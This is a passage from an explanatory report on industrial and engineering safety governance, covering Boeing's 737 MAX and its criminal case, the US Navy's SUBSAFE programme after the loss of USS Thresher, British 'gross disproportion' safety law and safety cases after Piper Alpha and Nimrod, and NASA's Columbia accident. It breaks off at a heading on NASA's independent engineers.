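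There is good evidence that Boeing's leaders wanted to change its engineering culture. Harry Stonecipher, who had run McDonnell Douglas and became Boeing's president, said in 2004 that he had changed the culture deliberately, "so it's run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". In 2001 the company moved its headquarters from Seattle, where it designed its airliners, to Chicago. Boeing wanted a neutral location because it also had large defence businesses, but Larcker and Tayan point out that top executives communicated less with the airliner division's leaders after the move. Current and former employees told the House committee that schedule and cost concerns had gradually displaced technical judgement.

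Critics also point to how much Boeing spent on its shareholders. Between 2013 and 2019 it paid $17.4 billion in dividends and spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares, according to the economist William Lazonick. The total is about 20 times the estimated cost of re-engining the 737. Boeing could have afforded more testing, but it might not have done more even if it had kept the cash. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the MAX factory, warned that exhausted workers and late parts were making the aircraft unsafe. Pierson testified that when he said the military would stop production in such conditions, a manager replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. No evidence connects the factory's problems to the crashes.

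The timing fits the theory poorly. Fourteen years passed between the merger and the MAX, and in those years the merged company developed the 787, an expensive and technically ambitious new aircraft. As late as January 2011 it still leaned towards replacing the 737 with a new design. It changed course when a large customer threatened to leave, a threat the old Boeing could also have faced. Airbus also put new engines on an existing aircraft, although the A320 sat high enough off the ground to take them without such awkward changes. Muilenburg, who led Boeing when the MAX entered service, was an engineer who had spent his whole career there.

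Boeing also had serious design failures before its 1997 merger. Two 737s crashed in the United States in 1991 and 1994, killing 157 people, and investigators concluded that the rudder had most likely moved opposite to the pilots' command. Nobody appears to have compared how the company handled such hazards before and after the merger. The employees who contacted Congress chose to do so after the two MAX crashes, and they may remember the earlier company as better than it was.

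A more modest version of the theory is plausible. Competition from Airbus explains why Boeing wanted a cheap aircraft that it could deliver quickly and that needed little pilot training. The change in culture may help explain why so few people with power questioned that goal when evidence about MCAS emerged. In 2024 an expert panel still found a gap between senior managers and other staff on safety, but by then the gap could have had many causes.

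Boeing's executives denied that money had come first. Muilenburg told Congress that competitive pressure existed every day but "never, never takes priority over safety". He also said after the crashes that MCAS had met the company's design and certification standards. This may well be true, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure treated it as an argument against the rules, because an aircraft type that complied with them had crashed twice in five months.

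### The criminal case

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to pay about $2.5 billion. Most of this was compensation to airlines, $500 million was for the victims' families, and $243.6 million was a criminal penalty. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to the terms. The case was about what the FAA knew when it set the pilot training level, so Boeing faced no charge over the design itself.

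Prosecutors also charged Mark Forkner, the former chief technical pilot, with fraud. Forkner's lawyers argued that Boeing was using him as a scapegoat and that its engineers had not told him about the redesign. A jury acquitted him in March 2022, and no one else has stood trial in the United States over the crashes.

In May 2024, four months after a panel blew out of a MAX in flight, the department decided that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to build an adequate compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December. The two sides then settled without a plea. Boeing promised more than $1.1 billion in penalties, payments to families and spending on safety and compliance, and the department asked the judge to dismiss the charge.

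Judge O'Connor dismissed the criminal charge against Boeing in November 2025. He wrote that the government's agreement with the company would not secure the accountability needed to protect passengers, but that the law gave him no power to refuse. Some of the victims' families asked a federal appeals court to revive the prosecution. At the start of 2026, Boeing had no criminal conviction for the deception it had admitted in 2021.

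## US Navy submarines since 1963: engineers with separate authority over safety

Unlike the Boeing staff who certified the 737 MAX for the FAA, the engineers who control the safety requirements for US Navy submarines do not work for the managers who must deliver the boats on time. The Navy built up this arrangement after it lost a submarine in 1963.

### The loss of USS Thresher

USS Thresher was the first of a new class of fast, deep-diving nuclear submarines. It sank on 10 April 1963 during a test dive about 200 miles off the north-eastern United States, killing all 129 people on board, 17 of them civilians.

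Nobody has established the exact cause. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, then in charge of the Navy's technical requirements for submarines, gave Congress the Navy's best explanation in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003). The Navy believes that at least one pipe joint failed and seawater flooded the engine room. Spray short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to surface by blowing compressed air into the ballast tanks, but moisture in the air probably froze in the pipes and choked the flow. Bruce Rule, who analysed underwater recordings of the sinking for the Navy, later argued that an electrical failure came first and that flooding began only when the hull collapsed.

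Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints that had to withstand full sea pressure. During its last stay in the shipyard, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, and found 14 per cent substandard. If the rest were similar, more than 400 joints were substandard. The Navy had allowed the tests only on a "not-to-delay" basis, meaning they could not hold up the ship. The schedule therefore limited what the Navy could learn about the hazard before deciding what to do about it, and Thresher went back to sea.

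### A narrow programme built on evidence

The Navy set up its Submarine Safety Program, known as SUBSAFE, 54 days after USS Thresher sank in 1963 and issued the requirements that December. The programme aims to keep the sea out of the submarine and to make sure that it can surface if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that this narrow focus makes the extra rigour practical and easier to accept.

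Every structure, system and component that matters to those two aims lies inside a documented boundary. For work inside it, the Navy requires "objective quality evidence", meaning verifiable statements of fact such as weld records, test results and signed work documents. Investigators of the Thresher loss had found incomplete records, or none, for some of the work on critical parts. Under SUBSAFE a part without such evidence cannot be certified, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done", as Sullivan told Congress.

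This puts the burden of proof on the people who want the submarine to sail. It also removes one opportunity for bias, because according to Leveson the programme does not use probabilistic risk estimates, which people usually cannot verify. NRC staff could relax about Davis-Besse because they estimated that an accident was unlikely, whereas a Navy manager gains nothing by arguing that a leak is improbable. The drawback is that a list of requirements does not show how much each one improves safety, and the Navy may have to scrap a sound valve because its records are missing.

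Officials review the evidence on design, materials, fabrication and testing before a new submarine starts its sea trials, and again before they allow it to operate without restrictions. The submarine must then stay certified for its whole life. Anyone who later works on a part inside the boundary needs authorisation and must leave a signed record. Crews and shipyards must also repeat certain inspections at fixed intervals, and if one is overdue, the Navy can forbid the submarine to dive. USS Boise reached the end of its permitted diving period in February 2017, when the Navy's shipyards had no room to overhaul it. It waited in port, and the Navy did not award the main overhaul contract until 2024.

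Audit teams of 20 to 30 people examine the records of individual submarines and the working practices of shipyards, contractors and headquarters. About four-fifths of each team come from other organisations in the programme, so the auditors learn from the visit too. Headquarters staff attend annual training, where they watch a film about Thresher and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. The Navy also uses the Challenger launch as a training case.

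### Three offices and one signature

The programme divides authority over each submarine among three offices. The programme manager is responsible for cost, schedule and quality, and must comply with the safety requirements. The technical authority, a group of engineers at the Naval Sea Systems Command, writes those requirements and decides whether to allow departures from them. The SUBSAFE office audits everyone else, including the technical authority. Leveson explains that a programme manager may choose only from design options that the technical authority has approved.

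To certify a submarine, the programme manager presents the evidence to a senior official with representatives of the other two offices present. Any of the three offices can stop the process until the problem is resolved. The official must also check that everyone agrees and discuss any dissent. Roger Boisjoly and his fellow engineers at Thiokol, by contrast, could only try to persuade managers, who then voted without them.

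The separation was less complete on the organisation chart. NASA (2002), comparing its own methods with the Navy's, recorded that one admiral was then responsible for building new submarines and also ran the directorate that contained the SUBSAFE office. The office therefore had the same superior as the managers it audited, although NASA thought it remained independent. The technical authority was under a different admiral.

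Most of what outsiders know about these arrangements comes from people who took part in them. Sullivan was defending his own programme, Leveson thanks three insiders for their help, and the Navy reviewed NASA's report for accuracy. These sources describe the rules in detail but contain much less about how often engineers gave way.

### What happens to a part that fails inspection

Suppose an inspector finds that the wall of a new seawater valve is thinner than the drawing allows. The submarine is due to leave the yard in six weeks, and a replacement will take four months.

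The yard records the fault and, if it is significant, must send headquarters a first report within 24 hours. The programme manager can then properly consider cost. Repairing the valve by an approved method may be cheaper than replacing it, and paying for a rush order may be cheaper than keeping the submarine in the yard. All of these options would end with a valve that meets the requirement.

If the manager would rather keep the thin valve, the yard has to ask for a formal waiver. Local engineers can approve small departures within written limits, but anything larger goes to the technical authority. The engineer responsible for that subject must identify the risk and may approve the valve only if the risk is acceptable. The programme manager and the SUBSAFE office take part in the discussion, but neither can grant the waiver, and the cost of a four-month wait does not justify one. If the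 engineer refuses, the manager has to repair or replace the valve. If the engineer agrees, the waiver becomes part of the submarine's permanent records, where auditors can find it. At NASA, Lawrence Mulloy waived the launch constraint on the shuttle's seals, which a Navy programme manager would not have had the authority to do.

Cost can still influence the decision indirectly. The engineer knows that the submarine is waiting, and probably knows that nobody would have requested the waiver if a new valve had been in stock. "Acceptable" is also a judgement, with no numerical limit for an auditor to check. NASA reported that the Navy made minimal use of waivers, but did not say how many requests the engineers refused.

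The Navy considers cost more openly when it writes or revises safety requirements. It designed the Virginia class to be affordable after the Cold War, and reviewed the safety documents with its contractors to find savings that kept "the intent and force of the requirements". One way was to accept a contractor's own procedure as equivalent. Maintenance planners have also used decades of reliability data to relax schedules from the late 1960s, and they can postpone work to save money if the submarine still meets its safety requirements. In these reviews, engineers can consider what a rule costs without a decision pending on a particular submarine.

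The technical authority also needs its own budget. By 1998 the Naval Sea Systems Command was losing about 750 engineers a year. It had hired 1,000 by 2002, for a net gain of 300, but Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that he still worried about its ability to oversee submarine construction and maintenance. The office could refuse waivers but might struggle to judge them well with too few experts.

### How much the loss record proves

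Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines (Leveson lists 15) to causes other than combat, about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men on board and had no SUBSAFE certification.

At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 20 submarines in the 60 years after Thresher. If losses are independent, the chance of losing no more than one is about 1 in 23 million. Submarines clearly became safer, but they had already started to do so before 1963. Only three of the losses on Leveson's list came after the Second World War. The Cochino sank in 1949 after a battery fire, and the Stickleback sank in 1958 after colliding with a destroyer escort. SUBSAFE does little to prevent either kind of accident, so Thresher is the only one of the three that it addresses. The calculated probability therefore depends heavily on which earlier losses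 are used for comparison.

| Earlier losses used for the rate | Expected losses in 60 years | Chance of one or none |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 from 1915 to 1963 | 20 | 1 in 23 million |
| The 3 from 1945 to 1963 | 10 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Thresher only, 1945 to 1963 | about 3 | 1 in 6 |

The last row is based on a single accident, so the true rate could have been much higher or lower. The fleet has also shrunk, from well over 100 boats during the Cold War to about 70, and nuclear submarines spend less time on the surface, where other ships can hit them. But modern submarines dive deeper than most of those on the old list, which makes a failed pipe more dangerous. The Navy also improved the equipment after Thresher, including the systems for blowing the ballast tanks, which a navy could have done without dividing authority between three offices.

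The loss of Scorpion is weaker evidence for SUBSAFE than it first appears, because the programme's inspections would probably not have saved the crew. Leveson thinks the most likely cause was one of Scorpion's own torpedoes exploding inside the submarine. Under Cold War pressure to keep submarines at sea, the Navy's top officer had approved a shorter overhaul and postponed the SUBSAFE inspections, and the Navy never made the design changes to Scorpion that followed the loss of Thresher. Leveson adds that the programme's own high standards had made critical parts scarce.

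The 2005 accident involving USS San Francisco is more direct evidence. The submarine ran head-on into an undersea mountain, killing one sailor and wrecking the bow. The pressure hull held, the emergency surfacing system worked, and the submarine returned to port under its own power. The programme exists to make this kind of recovery possible, although a strong hull design also contributed.

### The failures SUBSAFE missed

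After the Navy ordered a review in 1984, audits found discrepancies and several certified components broke down. A panel of senior engineers concluded that twenty years without losing a certified submarine had made people in the programme complacent, and that they had begun to treat standards as goals. This resembles the drift that Rasmussen described, but it happened in an organisation that existed to prevent such drift.

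Until 1986 the auditors examined only individual submarines, and people assumed that a yard that had passed one audit would pass the next. Afterwards they also audited the organisations doing the work, including their most senior managers, every two years. The Navy found this problem through its own review, which the Challenger accident in January 1986 made more urgent.

The Navy's submarine safety program did not find the worst known breach of its evidence rules. Elaine Thomas was director of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, that made steel castings for submarine hulls. From 1985 to 2017 she falsified strength and toughness results for more than 240 batches of steel, about half of what the foundry produced for the Navy. The parts went into 30 submarines, according to the Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing*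 (2022). In 2002, 17 years into the fraud, a NASA team had noted with approval that several layers of checks reached down to the suppliers.

In May 2017 an employee in the foundry's laboratory noticed that someone had altered the test cards. The owner, Bradken, told the Navy but then hindered the investigation by suggesting that the discrepancies were not fraud, as the company admits in the Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (2020). Prosecutors found no evidence that its managers had known before May 2017. Thomas pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 30 months in prison. The Navy spent nearly $14 million and 50,000 hours of engineering work assessing the risk, and will have to monitor some of the parts. According to The Day's *Metallurgist admits faking steel-test results for Navy subs*, nobody alleged that a hull had failed.

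The motive does not seem to have been mainly commercial. Thomas said that in some cases she thought it was stupid to test the steel at −100°F (−73°C), and the judge called the fraud "a crime of pride and ego". She could have asked the technical authority to change the test, and its engineers could have judged her argument. Instead, she in effect granted her own waivers. The false cards looked valid to anyone who checked only the paperwork, so the Navy would have needed to retest some of the steel independently to catch her. Bradken has since installed a laboratory records system with controls against fraud.

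### Why the Navy could afford it

The Navy is the only customer for American nuclear submarines. It imposes the same requirements on both companies that build them, Electric Boat and Newport News Shipbuilding, so neither can win an order by skipping tests. The two companies cooperated on the Virginia class instead of competing for the contract. Boeing had to worry that American Airlines would buy from Airbus, but the Navy has no customer to lose when a submarine is late. The delay costs the Navy money and leaves it without the boat for longer.

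The builders still faced commercial pressure. In the early 1990s orders fell from five submarines a year to one every two years, and Electric Boat had to cut its workforce to survive. It could not save money by changing the safety requirements, and NASA found that having them clearly written down helped the company through the cuts.

Leveson thinks most of the programme could work in private industry, since a large share of the 40,000 people in it already work for private contractors. Those contractors still make a profit, but they follow the rules because the Navy insists on them. A firm selling to the public would have to impose similar rules on itself while its rivals did not. Even NASA, which has no such rivals, found it hard to set up an equivalent authority after losing the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

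A commercial firm would also have to decide which hazards to put inside the boundary. This was easy for the Navy because a submarine obviously has to keep the sea out. Boeing misjudged how dangerous MCAS was, and GM misjudged its ignition switch. If either company had reserved its strictest controls for the hazards it considered most serious, it might have left out the one that killed people.

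## British safety law: when cost may be counted, and how heavily

The US Navy's safety rules cover two submarine builders, while British law applies a looser rule, gross disproportion, to every employer in the country. Under this rule, an employer may refuse a safety measure because of its cost only after assessing the risk, and only if the cost far exceeds the benefit.

### The mine owner's calculation

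A miner named Edwards died when part of the side of an underground roadway fell on him, and his widow sued the National Coal Board, which ran Britain's nationalised pits. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the Board to keep the roof and sides of such roads secure. The Board argued that this had not been "reasonably practicable", and it pointed to the expense of shoring up every road in every mine.

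In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal decided for the widow. Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner escapes liability only by showing "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. The Board had not made this comparison. Some roads are much more likely to collapse than others, so the cost of propping up all of them did not show the cost of securing the dangerous ones.

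Asquith added that the owner must make the calculation before the accident. Parliament reused the phrase in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to protect their workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". In a prosecution, the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Regulators call the same duty ALARP, meaning that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable".

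The European Commission thought the British duty too weak. A 1989 directive made employers responsible for safety in every aspect of work, and under its preamble this aim "should not be subordinated to purely economic considerations". The Commission argued that the directive excused employers only for exceptional events beyond their control, so Britain could not also excuse them on grounds of cost. In June 2007 the European Court of Justice dismissed the case because the Commission had not shown that the directive made employers liable without fault, or that the British wording fell short of what the directive required. The court left Britain free to keep the gross disproportion test but did not endorse it as the right one.

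### Three bands of risk

Edwards gave employers a way to compare risk with cost but no figure for a risk too high to accept regardless of cost. Sir Frank Layfield, who chaired the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended in 1987 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, publish such figures. HSE did so for nuclear power in 1988. It extended the scheme to all industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which sorts risks by a person's yearly chance of death.

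| Yearly chance of death | Band | How cost enters |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Unacceptable | The firm must reduce the risk or stop, whatever the cost |
| From there down to 1 in 1,000,000 | Tolerable if ALARP | The firm may refuse a measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable | The legal duty remains, but inspectors do not normally press for more |

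The scheme therefore adds risk limits to the gross disproportion test. The limits are generous. Someone who faced a 1 in 1,000 risk of death every year for 40 years would have about a 4 per cent chance of dying at work. HSE noted that the limits rarely decide a case, and most cases are decided in the middle band.

HSE also proposed treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at once as intolerable if its chance exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. But in its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major chemical sites, HSE tells its staff not to enforce improvements where the only concern is the number of people a single accident could kill. It expects firms to make cheap improvements voluntarily and to leave larger ones until the plant is due for replacement.

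Nuclear sites have a similar exception. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) may let an existing plant run above one of its limits if nothing practicable would help in the short term and the operator has a plan to fix the problem quickly. Only the legal limits on radiation dose are absolute, as the economist John Fingleton (2025) explains in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, the report of a government taskforce. Fingleton writes that for a proposed nuclear installation near the upper limit, the industry takes "gross" to mean that a firm can refuse a measure only if it costs at least ten times its benefit. At the lower boundary the factor is one, which is ordinary cost-benefit balancing.

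### What an explosion is worth preventing

In a worked example that HSE published to guide its staff, an explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people and injure 340 others. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant has 25 years left to run, so the chance over that period is 1 in 4,000. The expected loss is the total value of preventing all the casualties, divided by 4,000.

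| Harm | People | Value of preventing one case | Expected loss over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | 360 | | £9,283 |

The total is the value of removing the danger completely. HSE then multiplies it by a disproportion factor. A draft of its checklist for inspectors, reproduced in UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), treats this factor as the ratio of cost to benefit above which a firm may refuse a safety measure. HSE has no formula for the factor, but it thought a figure above 10 unlikely even for so serious an accident, which gives a ceiling of about £93,000. A firm that wanted to use a smaller factor would have to justify it.

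At that ceiling the firm would pay about £18.6 million for each death it expected to prevent, ignoring injuries. But the total is small for a chemical company, because the accident is so unlikely. The ceiling also rises in proportion to the chance of the accident, so if the true chance were 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 100,000, the firm would have to spend up to £930,000. The best argument for a high factor is that it leaves room for an estimate that is ten times too low.

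HSE restricts how firms use such calculations. Firms must first meet established good practice, and the calculations mainly help them decide whether to go further. A cost-benefit analysis cannot excuse a breach of a specific legal requirement, justify an intolerable risk or be the sole justification for a decision. The firm's ability to pay is irrelevant, so a struggling company has the same duty as a rich one. A firm may count production lost in a shutdown needed only to install the measure, but it can't inflate the cost by pricing a more elaborate measure than necessary. In *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE also tells staff to subtract from a measure's safety benefit any danger it transfers to other people, such as the workers who install it.

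HSE also rejects what it calls "reverse ALARP", in which a firm proposes to remove a safeguard because the saving outweighs the extra risk. Although in economic terms £200,000 should be too much to pay for keeping a safeguard if it is too much to pay for installing one, a safeguard already in place shows that the firm once found it practicable. The refusal also prevents the gradual trimming of margins that Rasmussen described, since a firm could otherwise justify every small saving with a calculation.

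### Piper Alpha and the argument before operation

On 6 July 1988, leaking gas exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea run by Occidental Petroleum. The day shift had taken a pump out of service and removed its safety valve. The night shift did not know the valve was missing and started the pump when the other one failed. The fire then burst the pipelines that brought gas from neighbouring platforms. Managers on those platforms had kept producing because they were reluctant to stop without consulting onshore staff. The disaster killed 167 people.

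Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in 1990. Occidental's managers had received a warning that a fire fed by a gas pipeline could destroy the platform's structure within minutes, but they thought such a fire too unlikely to plan for. A government inspector had visited the platform only weeks before the explosion. Cullen found the inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use". Inspectors checked for breaches of detailed rules, and neither they nor the company had to ask what could destroy the whole platform.

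Cullen recommended that every operator write a safety case, a documented argument, supported by evidence, that its installation is safe enough for its intended use. Operators of nuclear sites and some chemical plants already wrote something similar. The government accepted all 106 of the inquiry's recommendations and moved offshore safety regulation from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to HSE. Under regulations made in 1992, an operator had to identify every hazard that could cause a major accident, assess the risks and show that its safety measures met the law. An installation could not operate unless HSE had examined and accepted its safety case.

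Cullen thought the main purpose of the safety case was to let the company assure itself that its operations were safe. It changes the order of decisions because the company must make its argument before starting, while the idle platform is costing it money. So the company, which has the most to gain from starting, bears the burden of proof.

No accident on the scale of Piper Alpha has happened in British waters since. That is encouraging, but safety cases may not be the reason, because Piper Alpha was a single event and operators also fitted emergency valves to the pipelines in those years. An installation with an accepted safety case can also be poorly maintained. When HSE inspected nearly 100 offshore installations between 2004 and 2007, it found the plant on many of them in poor condition.

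### Nimrod: a safety case for an aircraft assumed to be safe

The Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, just after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and reached a very hot air duct. The original designers had put the duct close to the fuel system, and later modifications, including the equipment for refuelling in flight, had increased the danger.

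The aircraft had a safety case that should have identified this. BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, compiled it for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to review the loss. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he judged the document worthless as a safety case and called its production "a story of incompetence, complacency, and cynicism". BAE had left 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified, and had let its customer believe that the work was finished. The case rated the danger of fire in the part of the aircraft where XV230 probably caught fire as tolerable.

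Haddon-Cave's explanation was that almost everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for over 30 years, so they treated the analysis as paperwork to support an answer they already had. Feynman had objected to the same inference at NASA, where earlier flights had also returned safely.

The review also blamed financial pressure. After a 1998 defence review, the ministry's logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20 per cent. It merged and reorganised departments, and engineers responsible for airworthiness took on other duties. A former senior officer told Haddon-Cave that getting ahead in the 1990s had depended on airworthiness, but by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget". The cuts help explain why the ministry missed the fault, but not the fault itself, which predates them. Haddon-Cave thought a competent safety case would probably have prevented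 the accident, but nobody can test that.

In 2010 the ministry created the Military Aviation Authority to set the rules for military flying and check compliance. Named senior officers became personally answerable for the risk to life in the aircraft they operate. The authority does not answer to the people who buy and fly the aircraft, but it belongs to the same ministry, so its independence is more like that of the US Navy's technical authority than HSE's.

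### Arguments written backwards

HSE had already seen assessments produced for this purpose. *Good Practice and Pitfalls in Risk Assessment* (2003), which Gadd, Keeley and Balmforth wrote for the regulator, lists the mistakes they had found. One was carrying out an assessment "to attempt to justify a decision that has already been made". Another was sharing dangerous work among several people, so that each person's yearly risk looked small although the expected number of deaths had not changed.

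Nancy Leveson, who praised the Navy's submarine safety programme, thinks the weakness is built into safety cases. In a 2011 paper on their use in regulation, she argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will find evidence that it is and overlook contrary evidence. She would rather engineers looked for ways it could be dangerous. Defenders can reply that safety cases allow for this, since a good one lists the hazards first and an independent assessor challenges the argument. But the Nimrod safety case failed even though it had an independent adviser.

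The bands can mislead in the same direction. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, complain that industry uses HSE's figures widely but incorrectly. For example, the individual limits apply to the total risk a person faces from the work, so a firm that checks each hazard separately can pass every check and still exceed the limit.

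The cost of a safety measure also depends on when the firm assesses it. Suppose that removing the risk of the explosion in HSE's example would have cost £50,000 while the plant was being designed and costs £500,000 now that it is running. Under the £93,000 ceiling, the firm would have had to act in the first case but may refuse in the second. A firm can therefore make a measure unreasonable by postponing the assessment, without falsifying anything. Asquith's rule that the owner must calculate before the accident does not prevent this, because the plant may run for decades before an accident. Cullen's demand for a safety case before operation only partly solves the problem, because by then the company has paid for the design.

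### The attack on gross disproportion

Fingleton's taskforce thinks British nuclear regulation makes firms spend too much. It called Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and blamed, among other things, decisions that were out of proportion to the risk.

Its strongest example is ONR's objective that people living near a site receive no more than 0.02 millisieverts of radiation a year. The figure comes from HSE's view that a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000,000 is broadly acceptable. Regulators assume that each millisievert adds 0.005 per cent to a person's chance of dying from cancer, so 0.02 millisieverts adds 1 in 1,000,000. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, almost all from natural sources and medical procedures, and a transatlantic flight adds 0.08. The objective only marks the point at which inspectors stop pressing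 for lower doses, but according to Fingleton, firms and inspectors treat it as a target to hit.

In another case, the designers of a Japanese reactor added expensive air filters during its British assessment. The filters cut the yearly dose from emissions by a ten-thousandth of the legal limit. On the regulators' assumption, this lowers the yearly risk of death by about 1 in 200 million for someone who would otherwise have received that whole dose. Even if 100,000 people would have received it every year for 60 years, the filters would prevent 0.03 deaths, worth £60,000 at £2 million each. With a factor of ten, the designers could have refused to pay more than £600,000.

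So the existing test may well have allowed them to refuse. An inspector's objection to the same reactor's fuel pool led to proposals that included a ramp in a structure 230 metres long, and Fingleton calls these "grossly disproportionate" too. After much delay, ONR accepted the original design. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, argued successfully for lighter earthquake protection on a new building and saved about £94 million. These examples support the taskforce's other complaint, that firms rarely calculate whether a measure is worth its cost and would rather pay than argue with a regulator. They are weaker evidence that the legal test is wrong.

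The gross disproportion test has an uncertain legal footing. The Supreme Court considered it in a 2011 case about factory workers who had lost their hearing, as Nail (2025) recounts in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*. One of the judges, Lord Mance, called it "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute, and lawyers disagree about whether that remark binds other courts. Fingleton adds that no other country uses the concept. That may be true of nuclear regulation, but workplace safety laws in Australia and New Zealand both include the test of whether a cost is "grossly disproportionate to the risk".

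The taskforce would replace gross disproportion with a test of what is "proportionate", considering the hazard, its likelihood, the possible harm and the cost and difficulty of the measure. If that came to mean a factor of one, the ceiling in HSE's example would fall from about £93,000 to £9,300. How much the factor is needed depends largely on how the risk was estimated. Where analysts already make cautious assumptions at every step, as they do for small radiation doses, a factor of ten adds more margin to an estimate that is already cautious. At Davis-Besse the estimate left out corrosion, so the factor would have been the only margin.

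Two of the taskforce's proposals also count the benefits of nuclear power at different stages of the decision. Under the first, ministers would weigh clean electricity against risk when they set the general limits, and a regulator would then judge each plant's hazards without considering how much the country wants the plant. The second would make it relevant in every case whether a safety measure might "prevent a desirable activity from taking place". A firm that is late and over budget could then use its own difficulties as an argument against a measure, although HSE has always refused to consider whether a firm can afford one.

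The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) promised to carry out the recommendations by the end of 2027. It was more cautious than the taskforce on gross disproportion, undertaking to define the term in law and keep the existing level of protection. Its summary reverses the test, describing a benefit grossly disproportionate to the cost instead of a cost grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and this error supports the case for a definition. The government left the dose limits and HSE's general framework unchanged and asked an expert panel to define the bands for nuclear sites by June 2026. It also plans to let ONR consider climate, economic growth and national security, which ONR currently cannot do.

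Barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, in *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026), expect that changing the test would affect every dangerous industry the 1974 Act covers. Operators of oil platforms and chemical plants could then refuse measures they must take today, although the taskforce's evidence comes almost entirely from nuclear sites.

The reforms are running late. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations, and the risk definitions were more than 90 days overdue, as Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*. Regulators have moved faster on changes that need no new law. ONR has published revised guidance meant to produce clearer and more proportionate safety cases, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026), and it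 has told inspectors that good practice is a guide to judgement, not law. It also consulted on its assessment principles until September, and the final version is due in December 2026, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026).

The two sets of critics want similar changes to safety cases. Haddon-Cave recommended short documents that the operator's own staff write and understand, after seeing what a long one from a contractor had missed. Fingleton wants the documents to serve the operator again instead of the regulator, mainly to save money. A shorter case is easier to check but also easier to fit to a decision already taken, so the operator's staff would still need someone outside the project to look for what it leaves out.

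## NASA from Columbia to Starliner, 2003–2026: independent engineers under programme pressure

People who look for what a project's own staff have missed need salaries that the project cannot cut. After losing a second space shuttle in 2003, NASA therefore gave some of its engineers a separate budget and the right to take disagreements as far as the head of the agency. That arrangement faced a hard test in 2024, when NASA had to decide whether two astronauts should return to Earth in a faulty Boeing capsule.

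### Foam and the missing photographs

The shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later a piece of insulating foam the size of a suitcase broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven people on board.

NASA's requirements did not allow foam to come off the tank, but it had done so on most earlier flights. The shuttles kept returning with nothing worse than damaged tiles, and managers came to see the damage as something to repair between flights. In October 2002 a large piece from the same part of the tank struck a booster, and managers let the next shuttle fly before anyone had solved the problem. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing Columbia's mission, wrote during that mission that the reasoning behind the decision had been "lousy".

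The engineers who assessed the strike on Columbia could not tell from the launch film how badly the foam had damaged the wing, so they wanted the military to photograph it in orbit. Ham asked other managers, but not the engineers, whether anyone had a formal requirement for pictures, and then stopped the request. The engineers needed the pictures to show that the shuttle was unsafe. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, found that they had been made to prove the danger, as Thiokol's engineers had been in the 1986 teleconference.

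NASA was then trying to finish the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, which required ten launches in 16 months. Managers had a screensaver that counted down to the date. Declaring the foam dangerous would have forced them to delay the next launch, due in March. The board concluded that the schedule had begun to influence managers' decisions, including the one about the October foam strike.

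Pictures might have saved the crew. At the board's request, NASA studied whether the shuttle Atlantis could have rescued them, and the board judged that this would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had known of the hole early in the flight.

### Engineers with their own budget

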